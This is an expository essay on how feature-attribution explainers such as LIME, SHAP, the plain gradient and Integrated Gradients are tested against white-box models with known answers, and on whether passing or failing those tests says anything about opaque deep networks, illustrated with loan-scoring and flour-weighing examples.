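# Whether tests of explanation methods on white-box models predict their behaviour on opaque deep networks

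## Why are explainers tested on models that need no explaining?

An explainer is a method for finding out what produced a trained machine-learning model's output. It usually produces a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. For example, suppose a bank rejects an applicant because of a model's score based on income and debts. A feature attribution might attribute minus six points of that score to debt and minus two to income.

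Whether the bank needs an explainer depends on its model. Suppose the model adds two points for every $10,000 of income, subtracts three for every $10,000 of debt, and refuses any application with a total below zero. Anyone can read that rule and see why an application failed. Models whose reasoning a person can read directly are called white-box models. They include small decision trees, which sort cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose instead that the bank trains a deep neural network on its past loans. Its engineers can print out the network's millions of weights and still not know why this applicant got a low score. Such a network is opaque, and people want explainers for models of this kind.

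Researchers test explainers on points systems and decision trees because checking an explanation requires ground truth, a known correct answer, and these simple models provide one. The results are useful for deep networks only if a good score on a simple model is evidence that the explainer also works on a network, which is still an open question.

### How four explainers arrive at their numbers

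Among well-known explainers, LIME and the KernelSHAP version of SHAP only send inputs to the model and collect outputs, so they work on any model. These input-output explainers are often called model-agnostic. Two other well-known explainers, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, need derivatives, which in practice means access to the model's internals. The points system is a running example. The applicant has an income of 5 and debts of 4, in tens of thousands of dollars, and scores 2×5 − 3×4 = −2. The average applicant has an income of 6 and debts of 2, and scores 6.

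LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs them through the model, gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of that simple model are the explanation:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

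Here $f$ is the model under study, $g$ is the simple one, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ lists which of its features are on or off. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features. If "off" means "set to the average applicant's value", and the cap allows both features, $g$ fits the points system exactly, giving −2 for income and −6 for debt.

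SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Features join the team one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average change in output that its arrival brings:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only one additive attribution method has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee this. Computing exact Shapley values requires going through every subset of features,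 so KernelSHAP estimates them with a LIME-style regression that uses a special weighting. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, which again gives −2 and −6 for the applicant. These add up to −8, the difference between the model's outputs for this applicant and the average one.

The plain gradient is older. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it at a time when, in their view, decision trees were the only classifiers that explained single decisions. They took the derivative of the predicted probability with respect to each feature, $\nabla p(x)|_{x=x_0}$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did the same for image networks, one derivative per pixel. Their argument starts from a linear model, where the size of a weight measures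 the importance of its pixel, and then treats the network as roughly linear around one image:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

$S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $I_0$ is the image. In the points system, the gradient for every applicant is 2 for income and −3 for debt.

Integrated Gradients repairs a defect in the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the defect with a network of one unit, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x=1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only input gets no credit for the change. Their remedy is to pick a baseline input $x'$, walk in a straight line from there to the real input, and accumulate gradients along the way:

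$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the one-unit network this gives 1, as it should. The attributions always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the loan example, the attributions are −2 and −6 when the baseline is the average applicant, and +10 and −12 when it is an applicant with no income and no debt.

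So even on a one-line model, income can count for +10 or −2. Both figures are correct, because the first compares the applicant with somebody who has nothing and the second with the average applicant. Methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

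Disagreements between explainers are harder to account for on real networks. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) compared all four explainers on a single prediction of diabetes by one neural network. The gradient ranked a score for family history of diabetes first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. SHAP also counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes, but LIME and Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes. Some of this disagreement may come from different conventions and some from error, but nobody can tell how much by looking at the network.

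### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that if anyone could extract the true contribution of each feature from a black box, it would not be a black box and would need no explainer. Lundberg and Lee had earlier remarked that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The true contributions needed to check an explanation are therefore available mainly for models that nobody needs explained.

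Researchers have devised many substitute tests for cases where the correct explanation is unknown. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications with metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Most substitute tests have what Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem: when an explanation scores badly, the score doesn't show whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

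Tests that delete features are the clearest case. The tester removes the features that the explainer ranks highest and measures how much the output changes, which should be a lot if those features are important. One version, Importance by Deletion, replaces them with a neutral value such as the dataset average and computes $|f(x')-f(x)|/|x-x'|$, where $x'$ is now the altered input. Akhavan Rahnama gives the example of an image network that correctly labels a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small bird. Suppose LIME rightly marks the bird's body as important, but the network still outputs a bird label after the tester blanks out the body. LIME then scores poorly, although Akhavan Rahnama attributes the fault to the network.

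"Fault" is a slightly odd word for this, because the network's computation is the thing being explained. The problem is that its output on a photograph with a hole in it doesn't reliably show what it was using in the intact one. The example also assumes that LIME was right about the body, which nobody can check independently. But the practical conclusion still holds, and the same thing would happen at the bank, where blanking out the income of somebody with a large mortgage would give the network an applicant unlike any in its training data.

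Retraining the network on data without the deleted features gets rid of the strange inputs, but then the tester is testing a different network from the one the explainer explained. Related tests add a little noise to the input and penalise explainers whose output changes a lot. But the network's own output may change sharply near a decision boundary, and a faithful explanation would then have to change sharply too.

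Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that every empirical test they could think of mixed up side effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They gave up on such tests and argued from axioms instead. Akhavan Rahnama is therefore not quite right when he writes that, to his knowledge, no earlier study had highlighted the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues also noted in passing that deleting a feature is less of a worry with linear or logistic models, which are too simple for this to cause strange interactions. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) still calls for a metric that exposes the weaknesses of the attribution method rather than those of the network.

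With synthetic data, the tester writes the rule that generates the labels, but a network trained on the data may not have learned that rule. In a dataset called Orange Skin, there are ten random features, and the label depends on the first four through $P(Y=1\mid X)\propto\exp(\sum_{i=1}^{4}X_i^2-4)$. The tester trains a network on the data and expects an explainer to identify those four. If the explainer also identifies the seventh, it may be wrong, or it may be correctly reporting an accidental pattern that the network picked up in that feature. Showing that a network has learned the rule behind its data is about as hard as explaining the network. Akhavan Rahnama reports an actual mismatch in a synthetic dataset from the OpenXAI benchmark, where the official answer key for one cluster of points assigns no importance to a feature that the trained network's nearest decision boundary plainly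 uses.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, try to close that gap by deriving the correct answer from the network itself. They extend a framework that uses artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts. A tester can remove the wings from such a picture without leaving a hole, and they treat the drop in the network's output, $g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$, as the true importance of part $S_j$. This is better than trusting the data generator, but it measures importance by removing one part at a time. If either the wings or the beak would be enough for the network, removing one of them alone changes nothing. Both then get a true importance of zero, and an explainer that correctly named them would get a lower score.

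With a white-box model the tester does not have to guess what the model learned. In a logistic regression, for instance, the logarithm of the odds is a plain sum:

$$\log\frac{P(y=c\mid x)}{P(y\neq c\mid x)}=\sum_{m}w_m x_m$$

Each term $w_m x_m$ in a linear model can serve as the true contribution of feature $m$, and it comes straight from the model, without assumptions about the data or altered inputs. If an explainer reports something else, the model cannot be at fault. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the only family of tests that rules out the model as the source of the error. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the typical models in its online catalogue of evaluation methods: linear regressions, additive models, decision trees and small neural networks with hand-set weights.

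The LIME paper already contained such a test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. The researchers concluded that LIME's explanations are faithful to the models, which is fair for the models they tested. The paper also applies LIME to Inception, Google's image network, where the evidence is that the highlighted patches look sensible to a person.

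*ShapBPT* (2026) introduces an explainer for images and first tests it on a black-box model, using the outline of the object in each picture as the answer key. That key may be wrong, since a model may recognise an object from a few details or from weak correlations. A second experiment, on 574 images, therefore replaces the model with a white-box formula, $\nu(S)=|S\cap G|/|G|$, the share of the object's pixels $G$ that are visible in the selection $S$. This makes the key correct by construction. However, the experiment had to exclude explainers that use a network's internal activations, because the formula has none, and *ShapBPT* acknowledges that the set-up is less realistic than a deep model.

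When an explainer scores poorly, the answer key may also be at fault. In the points system, the logistic-regression recipe gives income a contribution of 2×5 = +10, but the exact SHAP value is −2 because SHAP measures from the average applicant. The two agree only if the features are first shifted so that their averages are zero. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) scored LIME and SHAP against this key on 20 datasets. The rank correlation with the key was sometimes small or even negative, and data preprocessing had a large effect, especially for logistic regression. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to the key rather than the explainers.

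### True to the model or true to the data

The trouble with synthetic data arises because people mean two different things by "the right explanation". Suppose borrowers default because their work is irregular, and people with irregular work also tend to move house often. The bank's network relies on the number of recent moves and ignores the employment record. Irregular work then explains why people default, but the moves explain why the network refused a particular applicant. If that applicant found steady work without moving again, the score would not change.

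Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, traced this split inside SHAP. The split depends on how unknown features are filled in when computing $v(S)$. One option is to use values that usually go with the known features, $E[f(x)\mid S]$, which gives what they call observational Shapley values. The other is to fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones, $E[f(x)\mid do(S)]$, which gives interventional values. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while observational values gave it some because it is correlated with features that the model does use.

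Whether the interventional or the observational ranking is better depends on the task. Using real loan data, Chen and colleagues changed up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model on it. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because a sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest.

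In research on explainers, faithfulness normally means truth to the model, which is what a white-box test measures, but it is easy to slip into measuring something else. Rawal and colleagues object that many answer keys fix one correct explanation per input, whatever the model, so two models with the same predictions but different reasoning get the same key. Their alternative, AXE, needs no key. It scores an explanation by how well a nearest-neighbour classifier can recover the model's predictions from the top-ranked features alone. But a feature that the model ignores can still predict the model's output well if it is correlated with one that the model uses, so the employment record in the loan example might score well.

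### From the simple model to the network

Akhavan Rahnama, the strongest advocate of white-box tests, does not claim that they settle how accurate explainers are on deep networks. He points out that developers built explainers for black boxes, so it is "not straightforward to conclude" that accuracy on interpretable models means accuracy on black boxes. Two years earlier, he and his colleagues had recommended their test as an initial check on a new explainer, before other kinds of evaluation.

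This worry concerns external validity, or how far a result obtained in one setting holds in others, and it applies to more than explainers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a specific dataset and learning problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, which they want stated explicitly. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) deals with cases where researchers cannot run the ideal experiment on the large models they care about, and one of its concerns is the external validity of results from proxy models. White-box tests of explainers are in a worse position than most proxies, because money alone would not make the ideal experiment possible. Researchers would also need to know the correct explanations for the opaque network, and they don't. Some have responded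 by building deep networks whose reasoning they know in advance.

Whether the results transfer is several questions, which can have different answers. One concerns accuracy. If LIME recovers 90% of the relevant features of a decision tree, does it recover close to 90% on a network? The plain gradient shows that accuracy may not carry over. On a linear model it returns the weights exactly, so a test that uses the weights as the correct answer would give it a perfect score. On Sundararajan and colleagues' network, which has a single ReLU unit, it returns zero even though the output has changed by 1.

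A developer may also use tests on simple models to choose between explainers. The absolute scores may not matter then, as long as the explainer that wins on simple models also wins on networks. This is a weaker requirement, since every explainer could do worse on a network without the order changing. But it assumes that the ranking on simple models is stable. In 2021 experiments by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, a permutation method beat LIME and SHAP by rank correlation, while LIME did best by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity on the same white-box models.

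An explainer that gets a simple model wrong may get a deep network wrong in the same way, depending on where the error comes from. Correlations in the survey data led observational Shapley values to assign importance to body mass index in a model that never received it as an input. Training a deep network on data from the same people would not remove those correlations.

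## How is the right answer read off a white-box model?

To check a feature attribution, a tester needs to know how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. A decision tree is a series of questions and a linear model is a list of weights, but neither lists these contributions, so the tester has to calculate them from the model. Researchers do this in several ways, which can give different answers for the same model and input.

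### Crediting the splits of a tree

Every node of a tree has a value, usually the average outcome of the training cases that reached it. An input follows a decision path, the sequence of splits from the root to a leaf, and the leaf's value is the prediction. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022), in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, derive the right explanation from this path in two ways.

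One recipe, which they take from Ando Saabas, credits each split with the change in value that it brings:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{t\,:\,\text{split }t\text{ uses feature }j}(v_{t+1}-v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the value at the $t$-th node on the path. A feature's credit is the sum of the changes at all the splits where it appears, or zero if it appears in none. The value at the root is not credited to any feature, and the prediction equals this value plus all the credits. If the model has many trees, the tester averages the credits over the trees.

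Their worked example follows one document through a tree that scores its relevance to a search query. The root has a value of 0.375. The first split, on a score for the document's web address, leads to a node with a value of 0.606, so that feature gets a credit of +0.231. A split on a score for the title then lowers the value to 0.532, so that feature gets −0.074. Even a calculation this simple can contain errors. The published key also subtracts 0.074 from a second feature's credit, apparently because it counts one drop twice. The root value and the credits therefore add up to 0.515 instead of 0.589, the last value on the path.

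The other recipe scores each feature by its share of the splits on the decision path. Four features appear on this document's path, once each, so each gets 0.25. These scores have no sign and don't add up to the prediction, but they correct a bias in the first recipe, which can give little credit to a feature used in many splits if each split changes the node value only slightly. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage also worried that node values are an unfair standard for input-output explainers, which have no access to them. They defend both recipes because only the decision path determines a tree's prediction, so it is hard to argue that a feature outside the path was important.

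### Two trees that compute the same function

That defence is harder to maintain when features interact, meaning that one feature's effect on the output depends on the value of another. Suppose a bank approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both a steady income (A) and a clean repayment record (B). Half of all applicants have A, half have B, and the two are independent, so the average output is 1/4.

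Take an applicant with both. In a tree that asks about A first, the value goes from 1/4 at the root to 1/2 after the first answer and to 1 after the second. A therefore gets 1/4 and B gets 1/2. In a tree that asks about B first, A gets 1/2 and B gets 1/4. The Shapley values are 3/8 each. The same calculation for other applicants gives:

| Applicant | Tree that asks about A first | Tree that asks about B first | Shapley values |
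|---|---|---|---|
| Has A and B | A +1/4, B +1/2 | A +1/2, B +1/4 | A +3/8, B +3/8 |
| Has only B | A −1/4, B 0 | A −1/2, B +1/4 | A −3/8, B +1/8 |
| Has neither | A −1/4, B 0 | A 0, B −1/4 | A −1/8, B −1/8 |

In every row, the Shapley values are the average of the two trees' credits, because the Shapley formula averages over every order of the features, while the path recipe uses only the order in which the tree splits on them.

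Both trees give the same output for every applicant, so an explainer that uses only inputs and outputs must return the same attribution for both, apart from variation due to random sampling. No attribution matches both keys. An explainer that ranks B above A for the first applicant gets a rank correlation of 1 on one tree and −1 on the other, and exact Shapley values miss each key by 1/8 per feature. An input-output explainer can therefore be completely accurate about the function and still lose points, and the points it loses depend on which feature the training algorithm split on first. That choice was arbitrary here because the two features are interchangeable.

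Counting splits doesn't fully solve the problem. For the applicant with both features, each tree uses A once and B once. But an applicant with neither reaches a leaf after one question, so one tree gives all the credit to A and the other gives it all to B. Both banks would still refuse this applicant if they fixed only the feature credited in the key.

One could reply that the two trees carry out different steps, and that an explanation should reflect those steps. An internal-access explainer could do that by reading the tree. But input-output explainers such as LIME and KernelSHAP have no access to the steps, so the tree key would test them on information they could not report. When the features are independent and the output simply adds up their effects, the order of the questions makes no difference and the problem does not arise.

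### Weights, or weights times values

A linear model adds up its features' effects, so the tester doesn't have to worry about order, but still has to choose what to use as the answer key. According to Akhavan Rahnama, the benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022) uses the weights of a logistic regression. For the points system in the loan example, that key is 2 for income and −3 for debt, whoever the applicant is. He objects that the weights describe the whole model, whereas the explainer is supposed to explain one prediction. He and his colleagues prefer weight times value, which gives +10 and −12.

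The choice of key can decide how an explainer scores. *OpenXAI* reports that, for a logistic regression on German credit data, one measure of agreement with the key is 0.995 for LIME and −0.001 for SHAP. It would be strange for SHAP to fail that badly on a linear model, so the key is a likely cause. When LIME fits its simple model directly to the feature values, its coefficients estimate the weights. SHAP instead measures each feature's contribution relative to the average applicant, so in the points system it gives income −2, although income's weight is +2. A correct SHAP value can therefore receive no credit when the key consists of weights.

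Weight times value has its own weakness, because it depends on where zero lies. An example from Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues shows this, though they use it to make a different point. They trained a logistic regression on the logical AND of two yes-or-no features and got a weight of 0.422 for each, with an intercept of 0.69. (The model imitates AND poorly, since it predicts "yes" for every input, but testing explainers only requires knowing what the model does.) For the input (1, 0), the key gives 0.422 to the first feature and nothing to the second, because anything times zero is zero. Suppose the second feature is instead coded with 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes", and the intercept and the sign of the weight are adjusted to keep the model's outputs exactly the same. The key now gives the second feature −0.422, so the same function has two keys, as with the two trees.

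Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, avoids this particular problem. The contribution of feature $m$ to the log odds of class $c$ is

$$\lambda_m=\log\frac{\mathcal N(x_m\mid\mu_{c,m},\sigma^2_{c,m})}{\mathcal N(x_m\mid\mu_{\neg c,m},\sigma^2_{\neg c,m})}$$

which compares how probable the feature's value is in class $c$ and outside it. If a feature averages −2 in one class and 2 in the other, with a variance of about 0.66 in both, a value of −2 adds about 12 to the log odds of the first class. A value that is equally probable in both classes contributes nothing, whatever units the tester uses. What remains is a constant for how common the classes are, and it belongs to no feature.

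### Classifiers written for the test

A tester can also write the classifier by hand instead of training one. A common test called fidelity checks whether an explainer reproduces the black box's decisions, but an explainer can do this while giving the wrong reasons for them. To address this, Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generated artificial classifiers with a known reason for every decision and scored explainers against those reasons. He concluded that this makes it easy to judge and characterise the quality of local explanations.

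Some of his classifiers are sets of rules. With a rule such as "refuse if debts are above 3 and income is below 6", the reason for a refusal is the rule that applied, so the key is a set of features and doesn't need to divide the credit between them. A tester can compare an explanation with this kind of key using the F1 score, which combines the share of named features that belong in the set with the share of the set that the explainer named. An explainer that names both A and B for the approved loan applicant gets full marks however it splits the credit.

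Other white-box models are based on polynomials, which may include sines and cosines. In Akhavan Rahnama's description, the tester finds the point on the decision boundary closest to the input and takes the derivative of the polynomial there. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when $x_1^2-x_2$ is positive, and the input is (1.5, 0.75). The closest point on the boundary is (1, 1), where the derivatives are 2 and −1, so these are the true importances. The plain gradient at the input is 3 and −1, which puts the features in the right order. Its first number counts as wrong only because this procedure measures the slope at the boundary.

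Researchers still use the generator. In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) used it to test a new explainer on classifiers with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 features. They generated five rule-based and five linear classifiers of each size and explained 2,048 inputs per classifier. At most 16 features carried information, so only the classifiers with 32 or 64 features included useless ones that an explainer should ignore. They also applied the explainer to large ensembles of trees trained on 18 real datasets, but they had no true explanations for these and had to judge it by other means.

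In a 2026 paper, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, including Guidotti, object that Guidotti's own rule-based classifiers can test only explainers that infer importance from inputs and outputs, because the classifiers contain no learned model for other explainers to examine. This is right for rules. A rule's output stays flat until the input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients adds up zeros. Polynomials have derivatives, so both gradient methods can run on them. But polynomials have no layers or activations, so testing explainers that rely on those requires a different white-box model, such as a network with hand-set weights.

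Miró-Nicolau and colleagues propose a different key for data in tables, and it favours one explainer almost by definition. They trained a small network on three features that take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The true importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when the feature goes down by one step. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the plain gradient scored 0.980. The runner-up, a rule-based explainer called LORE, scored 0.784, Integrated Gradients 0.642, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560. But for such a small step,

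$$f(x)-f(x-0.01\,e_j)\approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

where $e_j$ changes feature $j$ alone. The key is very nearly the gradient itself. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP compared the input with one where all the features were zero, so they were answering a different question and could have answered it correctly.

### The measure of similarity can pick the winner

Once testers have the right answer, they need a way to measure how close an explanation comes to it. Suppose the true contributions of three features are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One explainer returns 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and another returns 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30.

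| Measure | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.45, 0.25, 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the features. The explanation that starts with 0.90 gets a perfect score because its order is right, even though it nearly doubles the top feature and cuts the other two to a fifth of their true size. The explanation that starts with 0.45 is never off by more than 0.1, but it scores lower because it swaps the last two features. It is the better of the two by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

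Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues recommend Spearman's correlation for tabular data because users often see a short list of features ranked by importance. That is reasonable if users see only the ranking, but Spearman's correlation ignores how much each feature contributed. If a bank tells an applicant that debt was 90% of the reason for a decision when it was half, the explanation is misleading but can still get a perfect score. The group also warns that rank correlation is less reliable when a dataset has many unimportant features, because the order among those is more or less random.

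They also take absolute values before ranking, so the sign of a contribution is ignored. In the points system, the key is +10 for income and −12 for debt, and the SHAP values are −2 and −6. Debt comes first in both lists, so the rank correlation is 1, even though income counts in the applicant's favour in the key and against them in the SHAP values.

### LIME and SHAP on linear models

The largest test with keys of this kind comes from the same group. In 2023 Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues published a new version of their 2021 study, with 40 datasets instead of 20 and with linear regression alongside logistic regression and naive Bayes. They standardised the numerical features to zero mean and equal spread, and turned every category into a column of ones and zeros. They then used LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance to explain the predictions for cases held back from training.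 The permutation method replaces one feature of the input with values from other cases and averages the change in the output. They scored the explanations by rank correlation with the products of weights and values, or with the corresponding terms for naive Bayes, and wanted an average of about 0.7 or more.

In the 2023 version, LIME and SHAP both passed on every dataset for linear regression, and SHAP had the highest average score. The explainers did much worse on logistic regression and naive Bayes. On the Audit dataset, the best of the three explainers scored only 0.075 for logistic regression and 0.061 for naive Bayes. Scores also varied a lot within a dataset. On the Adult census data, the scores of LIME's explanations ranged from the best possible to the worst. The researchers concluded that nobody should trust these explainers in their current state for high-stakes classification.

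The pass on linear regression looks solid, but the failures are harder to interpret, and the conclusion goes further than the evidence. For the classifiers, the group gave the explainers the log odds instead of the probability, so that the explainers and the key would refer to the same quantity. But the log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, as is the output of a linear regression. LIME and SHAP therefore explained the same kind of function in both cases, yet they passed on linear regression and often failed on logistic regression. The 2023 version suggests that the explainers struggle because they fit linear models to probabilities, or because the classifiers have more complex decision boundaries. Neither suggestion fits logistic regression in this set-up, so the difference has to come from something else, such as the datasets, the explainers' settings or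 the key.

The results also differ between the two versions of the study. In 2021 the scores for logistic regression on Audit were 0.515 for LIME, 0.511 for SHAP and 0.703 for the permutation method, far above the 2023 maximum of 0.075. The permutation method beat LIME and SHAP by rank correlation in 2021, but in 2023 LIME came first for logistic regression and SHAP came first for naive Bayes.

In 2021 the researchers were surprised that the permutation method did so well, and said that they had no good explanation for it. Some algebra makes it stranger still. For a function that is linear in feature $j$ with weight $w_j$, the permutation score works out as

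$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(f(\hat x_k)-f(x)\big)=w_j(\bar x_j-x_j)$$

where $\hat x_k$ is the input with feature $j$ taken from case $k$, and $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average. This is the exact Shapley value with the sign reversed. Since the study ignores signs, the permutation method and exact SHAP should get identical scores. On standardised numerical data the average is zero, so both should also match the key perfectly. The Pima diabetes data has only numerical features, and in 2021 the permutation method scored 0.593 on it and SHAP 0.856. Something in the calculations must have departed from the printed definitions, and until somebody finds out what, a ranking of the three explainers doesn't mean much.

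In the 2021 experiments, SHAP ranked last of the three explainers on logistic regression with standardised data, by all three measures of similarity. It ranked first by all three when the researchers instead scaled each feature to a fixed range or used a scaling method designed to resist outliers. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

Some of this probably comes from the key, because rescaling moves the zero point on which weight times value depends. The permutation method helps check this because its own scores depend on differences from the average, which a change of units doesn't affect. Its rank correlation on logistic regression still fell from 0.55 with standardised data to 0.165 with the fixed range. On naive Bayes, where the key doesn't depend on units, it changed only from 0.629 to 0.626. But the zero point can't explain everything, because SHAP would then have done best on standardised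 data. It scored 0.396 there, 0.397 with the fixed range and 0.618 with the outlier-resistant scaling.

The choice of zero point also matters for categorical features. Suppose the bank's model subtracts four points for self-employment, and a quarter of applicants are self-employed. An applicant with an ordinary job has a zero in the self-employment column, so the key assigns that column zero. SHAP assigns it +1, because the applicant avoided a penalty that averages one point across all applicants. A table with many categories has many such columns, which fits the 2023 finding that scores on both kinds of classifier fell as the number of categorical features rose, but doesn't prove that the key was responsible.

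Correlated features did not make explanations less accurate in the 2023 version, although earlier researchers had blamed them for inaccurate explanations. Scores for LIME and SHAP on the classifiers rose slightly as the number of correlated pairs increased. The researchers suspect this is because their models contained no interactions. They also tested whether the explainers' average scores differed by more than chance. The only significant difference was between SHAP and the permutation method on linear regression. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, the results don't show which of the three explainers is the most accurate, even against the study's own reference answers.

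## What does a pass or a failure on a simple model imply about a deep network?

Researchers who test explainers on simple models usually argue that a simple model is easier to explain than a deep network, and that a method that fails at an easier task will also fail at a harder one of the same kind. They conclude that an explainer that gets a linear model wrong should not be trusted on a network. On this view, a pass is necessary but not sufficient for trust, so an explainer that passes still needs further tests.

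In 2023, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues thought it very unlikely that an explainer could fail on simple models and still be accurate on complex ones, so they recommended their test as a first check.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) gave a tighter version of the argument in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. A linear model is itself a neural network, with a single layer and no ReLU, so an explainer for networks should work on it too. A single linear model where an explainer fails therefore refutes the claim that it works on every neural network. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that the explainer works on the deep networks people train, which is the claim most users care about.

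### Three tests on one linear model

Kindermans and colleagues made their case with artificial data that have the same structure as weighing flour in a bowl. A cook weighs the bowl with the flour in it, then weighs it empty, and subtracts the second reading from the first. This is a linear model with weights of +1 and −1. With 500 grams of flour in a 200-gram bowl, the readings are 700 and 200. The second reading contains no information about the flour, but without it the model could not remove the bowl's weight from the first.

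Kindermans and colleagues would call the flour the signal and the bowl a distractor. A correct explanation credits only the signal, so it assigns 500 to the first reading and 0 to the second. None of the earlier explainers they cite, including Integrated Gradients, could solve the example by this standard, so they designed PatternAttribution, which could.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues would mark the same explanation wrong, because their correct answer is each weight times its value, which gives 700 and −200. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, instead want an explainer to recover the linear model itself, so their correct answer is the weights, +1 and −1.

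| Whose test | Right answer for the two readings | An explainer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Kindermans and colleagues | 500 and 0 | PatternAttribution |
| Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | 700 and −200 | Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros |
| Han and colleagues | 1 and −1 | The plain gradient |

No explainer can pass all three tests, so failing one isn't enough to disqualify an explainer. The disagreement is about what an explanation should report. If the cook misread the empty bowl as 300 grams, the model's output would drop to 400, so the model uses that reading. An explanation that gives the reading zero is true to the data rather than to the model. A failure on a linear model counts against an explainer only if the key contains the quantity the explainer is supposed to compute.

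### Simple models are not always easier to explain

Even with a suitable key, simple models are not always easier to explain. The plain gradient of a decision tree, like that of Guidotti's rule-based classifiers, is zero for almost every input, and a tester knows this before running the test. A network with smooth activations usually has non-zero gradients, so the method's failure on the tree does not predict that it will fail on the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explainers, attributes many failures to this kind of mismatch between a method and the question people use it to answer.

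The tree result is still a useful warning. Suppose we replace the tree's threshold at $t$ with a smooth curve, $1/(1+e^{-k(x-t)})$, where a larger $k$ makes the step steeper. Two units from the threshold, the slope is about 0.1 when $k=1$ and about 0.00000002 when $k=10$. A network that has learned a very steep step therefore causes the same trouble as a tree. The tree test identifies flat regions as a cause of failure, and the tester then has to find out how flat the network is around the inputs of interest.

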